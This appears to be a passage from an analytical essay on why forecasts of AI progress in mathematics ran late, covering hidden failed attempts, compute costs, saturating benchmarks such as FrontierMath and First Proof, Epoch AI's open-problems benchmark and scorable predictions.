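If the company ran enough attempts and kept records, it would see the same tenfold improvement with each new model. The public sees only whether the problem is solved. After two models, it probably still isn't, and a reasonable observer might conclude that AI can't do this kind of mathematics, even though the third model will probably solve the problem.

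The number of solved problems on a list shows the same jump only if many of the problems are about equally hard. If the chances of success per attempt were spread evenly over many powers of ten, each new model could solve roughly the same number of additional problems, and the total would climb steadily. So the 32 famous problems solved in six months suggest either that many were about equally hard for AI or that AI began improving faster. Without the failure records, outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more.

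Extra spending can produce the same effect. If the first model made 10,000 attempts instead of 100, its chance of success would also be 63 per cent, with no improvement in ability. This is one reason the undisclosed costs matter. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at $15 million or more. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for a typical October result. A forecaster could not have predicted from any benchmark that a company would spend $15 million on a single problem.

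Published failures are informative only if there are enough of them. Most of the models in *FrontierMath Erdős* scored zero, but each had only one attempt at each of the 68 problems. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem would score zero about half the time, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that is a hundred times less likely to solve each one. With 100 attempts per problem, the first model would solve most of the list and the second almost none.

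### Benchmarks that wear out

A test is useful for forecasting only while scores are well away from both ends of the scale. In September 2026, weeks before OpenAI's October release, the best score on the original FrontierMath was 94 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra resolved 3 per cent of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Someone might have concluded from the first figure alone that AI had nearly mastered mathematics, or from the second alone that it had barely started on open problems.

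First Proof, which tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished lemmas, is close to the same limit. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third batch, in October, the best system solved nine of the ten problems, up from seven in June, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra, without added machinery, solved seven for a total of $36. All ten problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, so harder questions would be easy to find, but graders would have to read longer proofs.

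Other AI tests cannot replace tests of proof. In May, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the leading systems by about four months across general benchmarks. But the open-weight system in the First Proof test solved none of the problems, and reviewers judged it weaker than the leading model from ten months earlier.

People also privately replace a test once AI has passed it. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists would have said that it would be time to panic when AI solved a Millennium problem. He is impatient with people who now say that of course AI can do that, and promise to reconsider when it does something else. Nobody can hold them to the earlier standard unless they wrote it down.

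### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems is an attempt to write the standard down in advance. It started with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains how it works. Working mathematicians propose problems, and an editorial board, made up of Bloom, Litt and Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, assigns each to one of four levels:

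- **Moderately interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and two or more independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid result:** a strong researcher would be pleased to solve problems of this standard regularly.
- **Major advance:** people across a broad area, such as number theory, would take notice.
- **Breakthrough:** most mathematicians would want to hear about it, whatever their field.

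Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed answers. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check a grid in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. But there are 2^446,224 possible grids, far too many to search by brute force. If a problem requires a construction that works for every whole number, the AI has to supply an algorithm, and the checker tries it on large numbers for which nobody knows an answer. Passing this test is strong evidence that the algorithm works for every whole number, but it isn't a proof.

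Epoch AI chose such checkers over Lean partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalizing, and partly because nobody can predict how much work formalizing a solution that doesn't exist yet would take. It runs the leading models four times on each problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run. It doesn't give models a percentage score, because it retires each problem once someone solves it.

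The latest total is from about August, when AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones, according to the comment on Understanding AI. That figure is almost certainly out of date. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and applied it to several that it had credited to people. Epoch AI suggests counting problems with this label as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories.

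The maximum score is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 40 per cent of the problems have no solution the checkers could accept, because the object either doesn't exist or is too large. On a list of 50, that is between 5 and 20 problems.

By mid-September Epoch AI had also removed five problems from the list for reasons other than a solution. Two turned out not to be important enough, two had unreliable checkers, and Epoch AI had lost confidence that the fifth had a counterexample small enough to check. At the launch, Epoch AI had presented one of the two with unreliable checkers as its example of a breakthrough. The problem was to find an algorithm that determines whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once.

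Assigning credit was just as awkward. In August, a team solved a problem about polynomials with the symmetries of M23, one of the sporadic groups. Epoch AI quotes one team member as saying that a sharp line between the human and AI contributions would be "practically impossible to draw". Epoch AI marked that problem as solved by humans, but provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix, which three people and Claude found, as solved by AI.

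Above all, the benchmark excludes most of mathematics because a program must be able to check each answer. Romik notes in the commentary for Epoch AI that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have suited the benchmark, because a program could check a zero off the critical line. A proof would not have been suitable, so the benchmark could not have included the year's most famous result.

### Is the missing target to blame?

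Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress even on mathematical tasks with clear targets, which suggests that the lack of a clear target in mathematics is not the main reason for their errors. The Olympiad has six problems, a marking scheme and a set date, yet three years before AI achieved a gold-medal score, superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance of doing so. FrontierMath has definite answers that a program can check, and Todd and most of his fellow panellists predicted much slower progress on it than occurred.

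Forecasters also underestimated progress outside mathematics. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast that AI would reach 23 per cent by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. It reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability, and it did so in April. Superforecasters even underestimated the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although revenue is a very clearly defined target.

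Todd gives two reasons for his errors, neither of which has to do with proof. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly fall back to the older trend. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 per cent, but it looks like almost nothing.

The direction of the errors supports the same conclusion. Nearly all recent forecasts predicted progress later than it came. If the only difficulty were that nobody knows how hard a problem is, some should have been too early and others too late. Hidden failures could explain part of the lateness, since people who see no solutions tend to assume that AI is nowhere near one. But they can't explain the errors on tests whose scores were public.

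Still, the worst forecast in the table is about unsolved problems. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a solution to a famous open problem to take 29 years, and it took 21 months, so they were off by a factor of about 17. In 2022 superforecasters expected an Olympiad gold medal to take about 13 years, and it took three, so they were off by a factor of about four. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent in roughly five years, and models came close in one.

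This comparison is rough because it has only three cases, involving different people, and respondents to a long survey probably think less about each question than forecasters on a panel. But Todd's account supports it, because he forecast both kinds of task himself. He says he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". He had to guess how wide the gap was because no test measured it.

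The accurate predictions about sums of three cubes are the best evidence that a measure of the remaining work helps forecasters, but those predictions also depend on steady growth in computing power. If computers had suddenly started to improve ten times as fast, the predicted dates would have been too late, even with a clear target. The unexpected speed of AI progress in general seems to explain most of the lateness in forecasts of automated proof, and the lack of a target explains why forecasts for open problems were so much later.

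### Forecasts that can now be scored

Romik's forecast in the July commentary for Epoch AI was specific enough to be unusually easy to score. He predicted that AI would prove at least one "genuinely dramatic" new result within a year, and it did so within about two months. He also expected that for at least a year any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and consist mostly of counterexamples and rare objects. This was reasonable at the time, since AI's most famous results were disproofs, but it had proved wrong by October. The proof about the zeta function's zeros ran to 199 pages, and Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 per cent. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by people over the past decade.

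Bloom and Litt both predicted in July that solutions to the benchmark's problems would come in a burst, followed by a lull. Neither said when the lull would come, so the prediction could be confirmed only by a long quiet period and could not quite be refuted. Bloom also expected people and AI to solve some of the problems together, and by September Epoch AI needed a label for such joint solutions.

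Litt made a firmer prediction on 13 September, writing that he found it hard to imagine the trend lasting another year but expected it to. Nine days later, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody can predict where mathematics will be in two years, or even in three months. Litt's forecast can be checked in September 2027, though "the trend" is open to interpretation.

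Forecasters could avoid that argument by using a fixed list. ProofAtlas keeps the ranks in its 6 October edition unchanged even after someone solves a problem, so forecasters could predict how many of its top 100 will be solved by a given date. They would first have to check that all 100 are still open, because only 148 of the 500 entries have a dated note on their status. *FrontierMath Erdős* offers a stricter test. Its budget is fixed and Lean's check determines whether a proof counts, so a forecast of the best score by the end of 2027 would leave very little to dispute.
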